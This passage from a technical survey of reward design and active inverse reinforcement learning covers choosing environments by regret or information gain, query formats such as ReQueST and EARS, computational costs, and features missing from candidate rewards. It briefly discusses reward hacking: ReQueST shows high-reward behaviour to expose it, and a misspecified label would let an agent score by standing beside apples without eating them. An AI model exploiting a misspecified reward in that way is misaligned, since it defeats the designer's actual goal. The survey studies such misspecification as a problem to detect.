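They combined these searches with two ways of inferring a reward. For small problems, they sampled from an exact Bayesian belief. For larger ones, they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to tell the expert's journeys from the program's own. This technique produces a single estimate without probabilities, so they ran it once for each environment the expert had demonstrated in and treated the estimates as equally likely. The resulting set of estimates only roughly approximates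 a belief, and after the first round it contains just one.

### What the regret score achieved

One experiment used a grid maze with three goal squares, worth 1 point each, and strips of lava, worth −1. The program could add, move or remove obstacles, but not the goals or the lava, and it received two expert journeys through each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava strips. In a second layout, it found all three goals but only some of the lava.

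When the program observed the expert in only one fixed maze, it never learned about the other goals, because the expert always walked to the nearest one. Random mazes did little better. Some sealed the expert in and yielded no information. In the second layout, the program had still not found all the goals after eight random mazes that left the expert a way through. Kleine Buening and colleagues present these mazes as illustrations, not as averages over many runs.

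The results of the experiment with 50 states are averages over five randomly generated problems. The learned rewards were tested on 500 environments, and the expert had demonstrated in only one of these, the unmodified original. Choosing environments by regret led to lower losses in every round than choosing them at random or staying in the original. It kept a small advantage even when the test used only the original environment, where one might expect more demonstrations in that environment to work best.

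The largest experiments used a continuous maze and four simulated bodies, built in the physics simulator MuJoCo, that learn to hop, run, swim or walk. The program could choose from 20 versions of each task, which added walls to the maze or changed the gravity and body measurements. Every method used 50 expert trajectories in total. The table gives average scores in 10 unseen versions, with standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

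| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

Choosing environments by regret helped in the continuous maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, and most of the improvement came from using several environments, however they were chosen. No selection rule worked in Ant, where the underlying inference method had failed before. Copying the expert's actions scored 69 in Ant and 130 in Swimmer, where changes to gravity and body shape hardly affected the copied behaviour. The benefit of choosing better environments therefore depends on how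 well the inference method works.

With a single environment in the continuous maze, the expert always collected three targets in the same order (right, middle, left), so the program learned a reward for that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the learned reward would penalise the agent for collecting the others. More demonstrations in the same maze did not significantly improve the result. With environments chosen by regret, performance rose steadily and levelled off at about 65% of the expert's after 25 journeys.

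One of the 20 mazes was a decoy in which the agent could not move, so every policy looked the same. Across five runs, choosing mazes by regret score consistently avoided the decoy and mazes that closely resembled the original, while random choice had no way to avoid either.

### What changes when the designer makes mistakes

The courtyard calculations assumed that the designer's answer was noiseless. Suppose instead that she chooses between the two routes according to the exponential formula used to interpret written rewards, with β at 1. She then usually picks the better route, and does so more reliably when the difference between the routes is large. The table compares the scores.

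| Courtyard | Gain, noiseless answer | Gain, β = 1 | Smallest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-minute detour | 1 bit | 0.51 bits | 0.75 |
| 12-minute detour | 0.81 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.5 |
| 6-minute detour, shrunk by 100 | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits | 0.0075 |
| No flowerbeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noise in the designer's choices reverses the ranking of the first two environments. In the courtyard with the 6-minute detour, a designer whose weight is −0.5 prefers the short route by only 1 point, so she picks the detour by mistake 27% of the time. With the 12-minute detour, designers with weights of 0, −0.5 or −2 all pick the short route at least 98% of the time, so picking the detour is strong evidence that the designer's weight is −5.

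In the shrunken courtyard, every designer answers almost at random, so her answer provides almost no information. Once the calculation includes noise, information gain also depends on the stakes, even without an explicit regret term.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this connection in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert acts slightly at random and that the reward is linear in known features. Their measure of information gain compares how sensitive behaviour in an environment is to changes in the reward weights with how much the program has already learned about those weights. Once the estimate of the weights is reasonably accurate, the regret in any environment in the set is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of them. Choosing the environment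 with the largest gain to show the expert therefore also selects the one with the largest bound on regret.

He and Dragan's shortcut simulates an answer without mistakes but still allows for mistakes in the update that follows. With β = 1, it gives 0.54 bits for the 6-minute detour and 0.64 for the 12-minute one. Both values are slightly higher than in the full calculation, but their order is the same, so the shortcut does no harm in this example.

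A program can also mistake an unpredictable answer for an informative one. Suppose a courtyard has two paved routes of the same length. The designer is equally likely to pick either, so her answer is as unpredictable as possible, but it reveals nothing about flowers. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier method makes this mistake and can request demonstrations from the same useless starting point forever. Information gain avoids it by subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if the program already knew the true reward. For the two paved routes, that leaves 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

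Bajgar and colleagues' own score combines the two ideas. Each action in each state falls into one of three classes, depending on whether it would beat the current policy's choice by nothing, by less than a set tolerance, or by more. Their program requests the demonstration that should reveal most about which class each action belongs to. They prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed to bring the policy within the tolerance with a chosen probability. The proof covers noisy experts but only finite problems. The program chooses where the expert should start in one fixed environment, but does not choose between environments.

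All of these scores need a value for β. In He and Dragan's experiments, the simulated designer wrote rewards with β set to 0.1 divided by the number of environments, but the inference assumed a β of 1. This overestimated the designer's reliability by a factor of at least ten, and overestimating it is riskier than underestimating it.

### The price of a proposal

Planning takes most of the time. With 500 sets of weights and 64 environments, the program has to solve 32,000 planning problems to propose one environment. He and Dragan's planner produces 2.57 journeys a second when it works on a single environment, so solving all 32,000 problems at that rate would take about three and a half hours. When it plans 500 journeys in a batch, it produces 157.72 a second. They report that a proposal takes about 4 minutes on one cloud server.

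Once the planning is done, a linear reward lets the program score a stored journey under any candidate with only a few multiplications. He and Dragan also reduce the computation needed for the normalising constant. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they include the candidate itself in the sum, but they pair it with the feature totals from the designer's proxy, which the program already has. This avoids computing a new plan for every candidate but presumably loses part of the benefit.

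Even at batch speed, the program cannot evaluate the whole pool. The development set has about 274,000 environments, and planning for 500 sets of weights in each would take around ten days per proposal. A sample of 64 covers about one environment in 4,300. If one environment in a thousand exposed a particular fault, a sample of that size would have a 6% chance of including such an environment. He and Dragan acknowledge that their search could be more efficient and suggest optimising over the environment's parameters directly.

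Batching works for the simulated car because smooth formulas describe its motion and features, so the planner can start with rough controls for hundreds of journeys and improve them all together by following gradients. This isn't possible for a walking robot whose feet strike the ground, or for a simulator that the program can run but not differentiate. Each of the 32,000 problems may then need reinforcement learning, which takes far more computation because the program needs many trial episodes to find a good policy. It also has to train again for every combination of weights and environment, since changing either can alter the best action anywhere. If each training run took ten minutes, a single proposal would take 222 days. He and Dragan call the naive approach intractable.

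Kleine Buening and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in this inner loop, and they kept the computation manageable by comparing few environments over few rounds. In the MuJoCo tasks, the expert demonstrated in five environments, and the program chose each one after the first from only five possibilities. For each possibility, it trained one policy for the best-guess reward and one for every candidate reward, which comes to 70 full training runs for the selection alone. The whole process took between half a day and a day on one machine. Since each round adds a candidate reward, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of rounds. The continuous maze, with ten rounds and ten possibilities at a time, needed 540 runs.

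### Making the search cheaper

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses environments by Bayesian optimisation, which can save effort compared with drawing them blindly. This method fits a statistical model to the scores computed so far, then uses it to predict the score of an untried environment and how uncertain that prediction is. The program next tries an environment where the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest, so it explores unfamiliar regions as well as promising ones. The score is again information gain, but the designer compares two journeys instead of writing a reward.

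Tung and colleagues compared this search with three random sampling methods, giving each the same number of environments. They tested a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot on a street network. The search led to more accurate rewards than the random methods, except that on the street network, showing people random journeys in random environments did better in simulation. This was partly because those journeys did not have to reach the goal and so varied more. People found them harder to interpret.

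Bayesian optimisation works poorly when an environment has many adjustable parts. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) used a grid with 225 cells, each with its own terrain. They trained a neural network to compress each grid into a much shorter list of numbers and searched over that list. For a street network with 36 adjustable quantities, searching over the quantities directly worked better.

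The search adds little computing time. In the small test problems of *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), estimating information gain took 6.2 seconds a step without Bayesian optimisation and 6.6 seconds with it, for the same number of simulated journeys. Drawing 200 rewards from the belief took another 20 seconds either way, so in problems this small, sampling takes longer than the search.

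A program can also plan for fewer candidates. *CRED* samples many sets of weights but plans only for a few that point in clearly different directions. This suits a search for disagreement because two nearly identical candidates will usually choose the same route. But it could miss a case where a small difference in weights changes the decision, such as penalties of 0.9 and 1.1 in the courtyard with the 6-minute detour.

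Villin and colleagues plan for only one estimate of the reward in each environment. Their method measures how sharply behaviour would respond to small changes in the reward weights, so it does not need to simulate many alternatives. They report needing up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with, including Kleine Buening and colleagues'. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, regardless of the number of environments.

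Small changes around an estimate are informative only if the estimate is already close. The method therefore starts with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates in each available environment. The theoretical bound on the warm-up's length grows with the number of environments, though Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter warm-up was enough in their experiments. Even so, an expert could not demonstrate in each of 274,000 environments, and a designer who has left a feature at a placeholder value does not start from a close estimate.

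The remaining way to save time is to compute each plan faster. The 2025 version of *CRED* says its slow step is training a separate policy for each set of weights, and suggests training one policy that adapts quickly to new weights. Work on behaviour foundation models pursues a similar idea. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes such a model as an agent that trains without rewards and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for a wide range of rewards, with no further learning or planning.

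Some of these models rely on universal successor features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these as predictions by a network that takes a state, an action and a set of reward weights, and estimates the feature totals that the best policy for those weights would go on to collect. He and Dragan's program spends its 4 minutes computing those totals. With a trained network, it could look up the behaviour of all 500 candidates in one environment almost at once. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) have already added a way to represent uncertainty about the reward to a pretrained model. Their method identified an unfamiliar reward within a handful of episodes, with very little extra computation.

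*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features the model has learned. This guarantee doesn't cover other rewards, for which the policy may be only approximate. A candidate reward might then appear to disagree with the others only because the network predicted its behaviour badly.

The model is also trained for one set of dynamics, while assisted reward design varies the environment. If every courtyard needed its own pretrained model, saving computation on the 500 candidates would require 64 long training runs. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) addresses this restriction. The restriction may matter less for He and Dragan's car, since their environments differ only in the starting positions of the other vehicles and the traffic cones.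 A model that included those positions in its state could in principle work for the whole pool, but a new road layout would probably require more training.

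## What the designer is asked and how the answer is used

Once the program has picked an environment, the designer has to answer a question about it. In He and Dragan's method, the designer writes reward weights, while in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, an expert gives a demonstration. In other methods, the designer chooses between finished rewards, scores invented behaviour or compares two lists of numbers. The questions differ in how much work they take to answer and in what a good answer can reveal.

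| The designer's task | What her answer reveals | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Write one reward for all environments so far | The behaviour she wants in each, if she finds weights that produce it | Repeated tuning, since a fix in one environment can break another |
| Write a reward for the new environment only | The behaviour she wants there | Tuning in one environment |
| Choose between finished rewards | Which behaviour she prefers, even if all are poor | Watching a few behaviours |
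| Score invented behaviour | How good or bad each moment is | Hours of watching clips |
| Compare two lists of feature totals | How she trades one feature against another | A short comparison, perhaps a thousand times over |

### One reward for all environments, or one for each

In the garden courtyard, the flowerbed penalty must be above 2 points per cell for the delivery robot to go around the flowers. In the courtyard where the way round takes 25 minutes, the penalty must be below 15 for the robot to take the quick route across a single flowerbed cell. A designer who wants one reward for both courtyards must therefore choose a penalty between 2 and 15.

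Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call this joint design. They propose independent design, in which she writes a separate reward for each environment. She could then enter 20 in the garden and 0.1 in the other courtyard, although each number would fail if she swapped them. The software combines her answers by multiplying their likelihoods:

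independent: P(w | proxy₁, proxy₂, …) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) × P(proxy₂ | w, M₂) × …

joint: P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy | w, M₁) × P(proxy | w, M₂) × …

M₁ and M₂ are the environments, and each factor is the likelihood from inverse reward design for that environment. Only the resulting behaviour counts, so entering 20 for one courtyard and 0.1 for the other produces the same belief as entering 5 for both, and the designer doesn't have to search for a number that works in both.

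Independent design also suits a loop that adds one environment at a time, because each new answer multiplies the existing belief by one more factor, while a new joint reward changes every factor. Both updates can still count repeated mistakes more than once. Under joint design, even a single wrong number enters the product once for every environment.

Ratner and colleagues tested the two processes on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one study, 30 people moved sliders to set the weights for a robot crossing five grid worlds. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each person tried both processes. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.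 People also found it much easier. In the grid worlds, its average rating for speed and ease was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the other process.

Part of this advantage could have come from the inference, since a robot normally follows a joint reward literally. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the joint update above to the joint rewards. This lowered their regret, but independent design still did better. The two updates treat the same behaviour in the same way, so the remaining gap presumably arose because people could not find one set of weights that produced good behaviour in all five environments.

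Three further grid-world studies, with 80 people each, tested when independent design helps. It helped most when it was easy to design a reward for each environment but hard to find one that worked in all of them. When the task had five features, the benefit was clearest if each environment contained three or four of them. If every environment contained all five, the two processes performed about equally, because the designer had to weigh every feature each time. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although independent design had lower regret in all four cases.

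In one of these studies, many different reward weights produced the right behaviour in some environments, while only a few did in others. People needed longer in the second, more demanding kind, but their answers there were more informative and led to lower regret. The improvement from independent design was also smaller in those environments and no longer statistically significant. A program that searches for informative environments will probably propose more of the demanding ones, so the designer may save less effort than in the headline results.

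The participants also had an easier job than a real designer. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path that the robot should take and asked for weights that would produce it. This let the experimenters measure regret, because they knew the true reward. But the participants didn't have to decide what the robot should do, or notice for themselves that it was about to drive over flowers.

### Choosing between finished rewards

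From a written reward, the program learns only which behaviour the designer likes best in an environment. Suppose the direct path across a courtyard takes 5 minutes and crosses no flowerbeds, while one alternative takes 6 minutes and crosses two flowerbed cells, and another takes 10 minutes and crosses none. The direct path is best under every flowerbed weight from 0 to −5, so the program can't learn from her reward which of these weights is right, even though the courtyard has flowerbeds.

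The program can learn more by offering her two deliberately odd rewards. One subtracts a point per minute and adds a point per flowerbed cell, which sends the robot along the 6-minute route. The other adds a point per minute and subtracts a point per cell, which sends it along the 10-minute route. She wants neither, but she can say which is better. If she picks the 10-minute route and β is 1, the belief changes exactly as it did when she designed a reward in the garden.

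Active Inverse Reward Design, a method by Mindermann and colleagues, asks the designer to choose between candidate rewards. In their example, they hoped to prevent a flight-booking assistant from buying an overnight ticket. They would offer the assistant's owner two rewards that ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 nonstop, but her choice shows whether avoiding a night flight is worth $2 to her. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of four options can give only four different answers, but if she compares the options in pairs, she can reveal the complete ranking, which has 24 possible orders.

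Offering a short list also removes the need to guess which other rewards the designer could have written, because the program supplied the alternatives. The normalising constant becomes a sum over two or five rewards, which requires much less computation.

Mindermann and colleagues choose each question by information gain, the same measure that He and Dragan apply to environments. To build a question, their program starts with one random reward and repeatedly adds whichever reward increases the gain most. Choosing five rewards from a pool of 100 this way takes a few hundred calculations, while checking every possible set would take about 75 million. In their tests, this shortcut did as well as a search over 10,000 random sets. The program does the planning for the whole pool in advance, so the designer doesn't wait for it between questions.

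Even a short list can be hard to judge if the behaviours differ in many ways at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which the program chooses most of the weights to fix and their values, and the designer sets the rest. She might see the delivery robot's route change as she moves a slider for flowers, while the penalty for time stays at 1 point per minute. With the other weights fixed, she can judge the result by the robot's behaviour, without having to work out a correct weight in the abstract.

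The experiments used a simulated designer and two simple tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and moving around a grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, offering small sets of rewards, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret in unseen environments than repeatedly asking for the best reward overall. The larger sets revealed more on the first question, but the smaller ones were better at distinguishing between suboptimal behaviours. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further, especially in later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to address the remaining uncertainty. Feature queries worked well with only one free weight.

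The simulation favoured the method in two ways. The program assumed a β of 0.5, the same value used to generate the simulated answers. The simulated designer also answered questions about large sets as reliably as questions about small ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They wanted to test real designers next.

#### Asking the same question in several environments

In the preprint *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) asks each question in a whole batch of environments to get beyond a single training environment. The program selects one set of rewards, and the designer picks the best one separately for each environment. The program updates the belief after every answer and carries it to the next environment, and eventually to the next batch.

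In simulated 12 × 12 grids, this version found the true reward after 10 to 30 belief updates, depending on the size and number of the batches. The single-environment version, using the same method of selecting questions, came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 updates but never found the true reward exactly. The fastest run needed only one question, but the designer had to answer it in ten environments.

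Liampas tried to reduce that work by accepting one answer for the whole batch, based on the total reward across its environments. The belief then failed to converge. A reward can be the best in one environment and the worst in another, so a single choice is ambiguous. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, separate answers were more useful than one compromise answer.

Another experiment introduced features gradually by setting some of them to zero in the early batches. The program needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance. The candidate rewards had weights for those features from the beginning, so the experiment tests how the method handles unfamiliar environments, not features missing from its list.

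Liampas intends the batches to come from environments that the robot meets in use, so the robot has to act while its belief is still uncertain. It therefore plans cautiously, for example by valuing each cell at its average reward across sampled candidates minus the variance. This made the robot more predictable, but it earned much less reward until its belief had almost settled. Liampas simulated all the answers with a program that knew the true reward.

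### Scoring behaviour that never happened

The designer may not have a list of features at all. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a neural network to predict how a person would score what the machine does. Their method, ReQueST, works in a loop:

1. The program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using behaviour that someone has already recorded.
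2. It uses the model to invent new behaviour, without carrying any of it out.
3. The person labels the invented behaviour with rewards.
4. The program trains the reward model on the labels and invents more behaviour.

The program looks for four kinds of behaviour. Behaviour with a very high predicted reward can expose reward hacking, because the person will mark it down if the prediction is wrong. Behaviour with a very low predicted reward shows what the model classes as dangerous. The third kind is behaviour for which several versions of the reward model predict different rewards, much as He and Dragan's program looks for disagreement between candidates. The fourth is behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

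A search that optimises only for these goals can produce behaviour that could never occur, so ReQueST also scores how realistic the behaviour is according to the learned model. Giving realism more weight makes the questions easier to understand but limits how informative they can be. In the video game Car Racing, some of the generated scenes were incomprehensible.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in Car Racing and a two-dimensional navigation task. Its reward models transferred to new starting conditions significantly better than those of earlier methods, but did no better than the baselines when the test conditions matched the training conditions. Inventing behaviour seems to help when the machine will face situations missing from ordinary data, which is also the concern of the delivery robot's designer.

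#### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the method with paid contractors. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples in a simulated arena. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, while trying to avoid the edge, to provide data for the environment model. Labelling took far less time. One contractor spent eight hours drawing reward curves for 500 short clips of invented behaviour, using a mouse to trace a score between −1 and 1 as each clip played. The program then produced another 200 clips, half with a very high predicted reward and half with a very low one, which one contractor labelled in two hours.

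The finished ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent, which received the true reward, collected all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, even in its best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording the exploration data.

The kind of label made a large difference. When the contractors could only mark moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the model had very few good moments to learn from. A curve also shows whether the agent is getting closer to an apple, so the model can learn from the other clips too.

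But a person's labels can be misspecified just as a written reward can, and the curves had this flaw. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to base the score on the distance to the nearest visible apple. An agent that maximised this score would walk up to an apple and stand beside it without eating it, because eating the apple makes it disappear. The researchers had to add a bonus by hand for moments when a high predicted score suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten an apple.

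These instructions also mean that the study tested whether people can express a given reward, not whether they can work out what they want. Only one contractor labelled each round, so the study cannot show how much the results would vary from person to person. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe behaviour, preferably before it causes damage. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this is difficult when a robot carries a porcelain cup over a stone floor, since nothing looks wrong until the grippers open.

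### Comparing totals without an environment

All of these methods need a simulator, a learned model or at least one environment in which to plan. EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), needs none of them. The designer gives preferences between imagined feature totals. For the delivery robot, the designer might say whether a 6-minute journey that crosses two flowerbed cells is better than a 10-minute journey that crosses none. The method works without checking whether any courtyard offers that choice.

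In the first stage, two language models build the feature list. One plays the stakeholder, who has goals for the task, and the other plays a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and what the system can observe. They propose objectives, drop those that can't be measured from the observations, and write each remaining objective as a short piece of code. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over an episode.

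In the second stage, the program draws random totals from those ranges, selects an informative pair and asks which is better. It then learns weights for a linear reward from the answers. If it treats the answers as free of errors, it selects pairs by a disagreement score. For each set of weights that fits all the answers so far, the margin is the reward of A minus the reward of B:

disagreement(A, B) = highest margin − lowest margin, if one is positive and the other negative

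disagreement(A, B) = 0, otherwise

Suppose each minute subtracts 1 point and the flowerbed weight could be anything from −5 to 0. If A is the 6-minute journey across two cells and B is the 10-minute journey around them, A's margin over B runs from −6 to 4, so the disagreement is 10. If B takes 18 minutes, the margin runs from 2 to 12. A is better under every possible weight, so the score is 0. The program can find the highest and lowest margins by linear programming, a standard way of optimising a weighted sum under constraints, so it doesn't need a list of candidates or a planner.

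This score has two weaknesses. One wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights, as if β were infinite. The score also grows with the size of the totals. In the example, ten times as many minutes and flowerbed cells would give a disagreement of 100, although the answer would provide the same information about the weights, so the search is likely to favour extreme journeys. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also have a version for noisy answers, which trains ten reward models and picks the pair on which the models' predicted probabilities vary most. Large totals have less influence in this version because a probability cannot exceed 1.

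The program considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, on the theory that people can judge such pairs more reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set this limit in advance and did not test it. If the true reward is linear, the limit loses no information in principle, because a series of two-way trade-offs can determine all the weights. But a designer might accept more damage to flowers when a parcel contains urgent medicine. Questions that vary only two features can miss this interaction, which a linear reward could not express anyway.

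#### Results in three domains

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, in simulators that Pan and colleagues had also used. Each task had two different true rewards. The researchers measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 simulated episodes, on a scale where 1 means it ordered every pair as the true reward did and −1 means it reversed every pair.

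In one set of experiments, the preferences came from the true reward. After 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two lockdown rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. A score of 0.74 means the learned reward ordered about 87% of pairs correctly. When the program skipped the first stage and used the simulator's raw observations as features, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the search then wasted questions on disagreements about irrelevant quantities.

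EARS also needed no more preferences than methods that learn from real episodes. However, the true rewards apply only to real episodes, so the researchers had to fit a substitute to label the imagined totals. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 episodes they later used for evaluation, which probably makes these results look somewhat better than they should.

In the other experiments, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals, written as a careful stakeholder might write it. On the insulin reward that put health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. The advantage was smaller where direct writing already worked well. On one of the traffic rewards, EARS scored close to zero and direct writing scored 0.27.

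No person answered the questions. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a designer about five and a half hours. A language model can do this work, but its answers then depend on how it interprets her description, including any gaps in it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train policies on the learned rewards. A reward can rank most episodes correctly and still give its highest score to bad behaviour that appeared in none of those episodes.

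#### Numbers in place of a scene

A designer who watches the delivery robot on a screen can notice things that its features don't measure. She might see it rattle past the bedroom windows and realise that she never thought about noise. Feature totals such as "6 minutes, 0 flowerbed cells" wouldn't remind her of it. They would also hide the fault in the counter that mistakes green paint for flowers, because she would see the count but not the path. Totals are therefore suited to finding the weights of features that she already trusts.

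They also don't show the order of events. Two lockdown policies can have the same average strictness even if one holds steady and the other switches back and forth every week. The designer can express a preference between them only if someone has already added a feature for policy changes.

The questions are quick and isolate a single trade-off. They can also cover combinations that the available environments don't offer. But EARS draws each total separately, without checking that the totals are compatible, and sets to zero any features that a pair does not vary. If the delivery robot's list included distance, the designer might have to choose between a 6-minute journey and a 10-minute journey that both cover zero distance.

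A program can learn the same weights for a linear reward from possible and impossible pairs of journeys. The designer may find impossible journeys harder to compare. She might try to imagine how such a journey came about and answer a different question from the one intended. She may also trade time against flowerbed damage differently at the extremes. She would accept a five-minute detour to spare one flowerbed cell, but she might not accept a 100-minute detour to spare 20.

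Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about impossible cases, and suggest a study with experts in each field. Simulated designers cannot settle this question, because they use a formula that returns an answer for any totals. The closest evidence from people gives some reason for doubt, since participants in Tung and colleagues' study found random journeys harder to interpret even though they could see them in a scene.

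## Features that no candidate reward contains

The program chooses environments for every type of query by looking for disagreement between candidate rewards. This search fails when the designer cares about a feature that no candidate contains.

### When every candidate is wrong in the same way

Suppose the delivery robot's feature list contains minutes travelled and kerbs climbed, but no flowerbed count. The program has four equally likely candidate rewards. All of them subtract 1 point per minute, but they differ in whether they subtract 0, 0.5, 2 or 5 points per kerb. Neither route through the garden has a kerb, so every candidate gives the 6-minute route through the flowers −6 points and the 10-minute route −10. The robot therefore drives through the flowers under any of the four. The designer's answer could not favour one candidate over another, so the garden's information gain is 0,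 even though the robot's choice has a regret of 6 points under her true reward.

Scoring by regret does not help. The quick route is best under all four candidate rewards, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' score is again 0.

If the flowerbed count is on the list with a placeholder weight of 0.1, the program treats that weight as uncertain. If flowerbed weights of 0, −0.5, −2 and −5 are equally likely and β is 1, the garden provides 0.61 bits of information. The robot would behave the same way if the count were missing, but the program can find an overlooked feature only if it is on the list.

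He and Dragan rule out absent features by assuming that some reward in the family produces the desired behaviour everywhere. They allow the family to be a neural network that computes a reward from raw inputs, which would remove the need for a feature list. But the inputs would still have to record where the flowerbeds are.

### Noticing the problem by chance

The program may also show the designer flowers when it picks a courtyard because the candidates differ on kerbs, and that courtyard happens to have flowerbeds too. If the robot's planned route crosses flowers in one courtyard in ten, regardless of the kerbs, a designer who views four proposals has a 34% chance of seeing at least one such route.

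The person watching the robot then has to notice what it gets wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested whether watching a robot helps people correct it. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot's existing training data neglected one of these goals. Before each request for three more demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, carried out the motion it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature.

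Naming the feature raised the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 after they received no guidance, and these two results did not differ significantly. The effects are small. The participants also knew all four goals from the start, so the experiment tested whether they paid attention to a goal, not whether they could discover one. Still, only naming the feature helped, and a program can't do that for a feature it doesn't represent.

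Merker and colleagues' program identifies neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who care about the distance to the laptop keep it fairly constant, so a distance that varies widely may need more attention. The program can measure this only for features on its list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses this kind of detection to choose which behaviours a person should compare, also assumes that the list of features is given.

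### Answers that fit no candidate

The designer's answers can also reveal that the candidate rewards lack a feature. Suppose she sees the garden and wants the longer route. If β is 1, a designer who cares only about minutes and kerbs would choose that route 1.8% of the time, whichever kerb penalty is right. With a fixed β, updating by Bayes' rule does not show that all the candidates predicted her answer badly.

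In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer β together with the reward weights. Suppose the program starts with β equally likely to be 0, 0.1 or 1. The probability that the designer chooses the longer route is then 50%, 40% or 1.8%, respectively. After she chooses it once, the probability that β is 1 falls from 33% to 2%. After she makes the same choice in three such gardens, it falls to 0.003%, while the four kerb penalties remain equally likely.

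A low β under every candidate means the designer is answering almost at random or the feature list cannot express what she wants. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. They give all the weight vectors the same length so their β values can be compared.

#### Tests with a robot arm

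Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The program's list had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the arm away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the list, the program's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

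The method can miss an absent feature that correlates with a listed one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from themselves also kept it away from the laptop. The program confidently inferred from one of these demonstrations that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had taken a direct route past the laptop. An environment with the person and the laptop on opposite sides would separate the two explanations, but the program has no basis for searching for such an environment without a feature for people.

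A single demonstration could also produce a false alarm, looking poorly explained even though the feature was on the list. The mathematically best way to keep the cup close to the table is to lower it immediately and then move it just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. With all 12 demonstrations, the program identified the right feature.

Bobu and colleagues also estimated β from physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

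estimated β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

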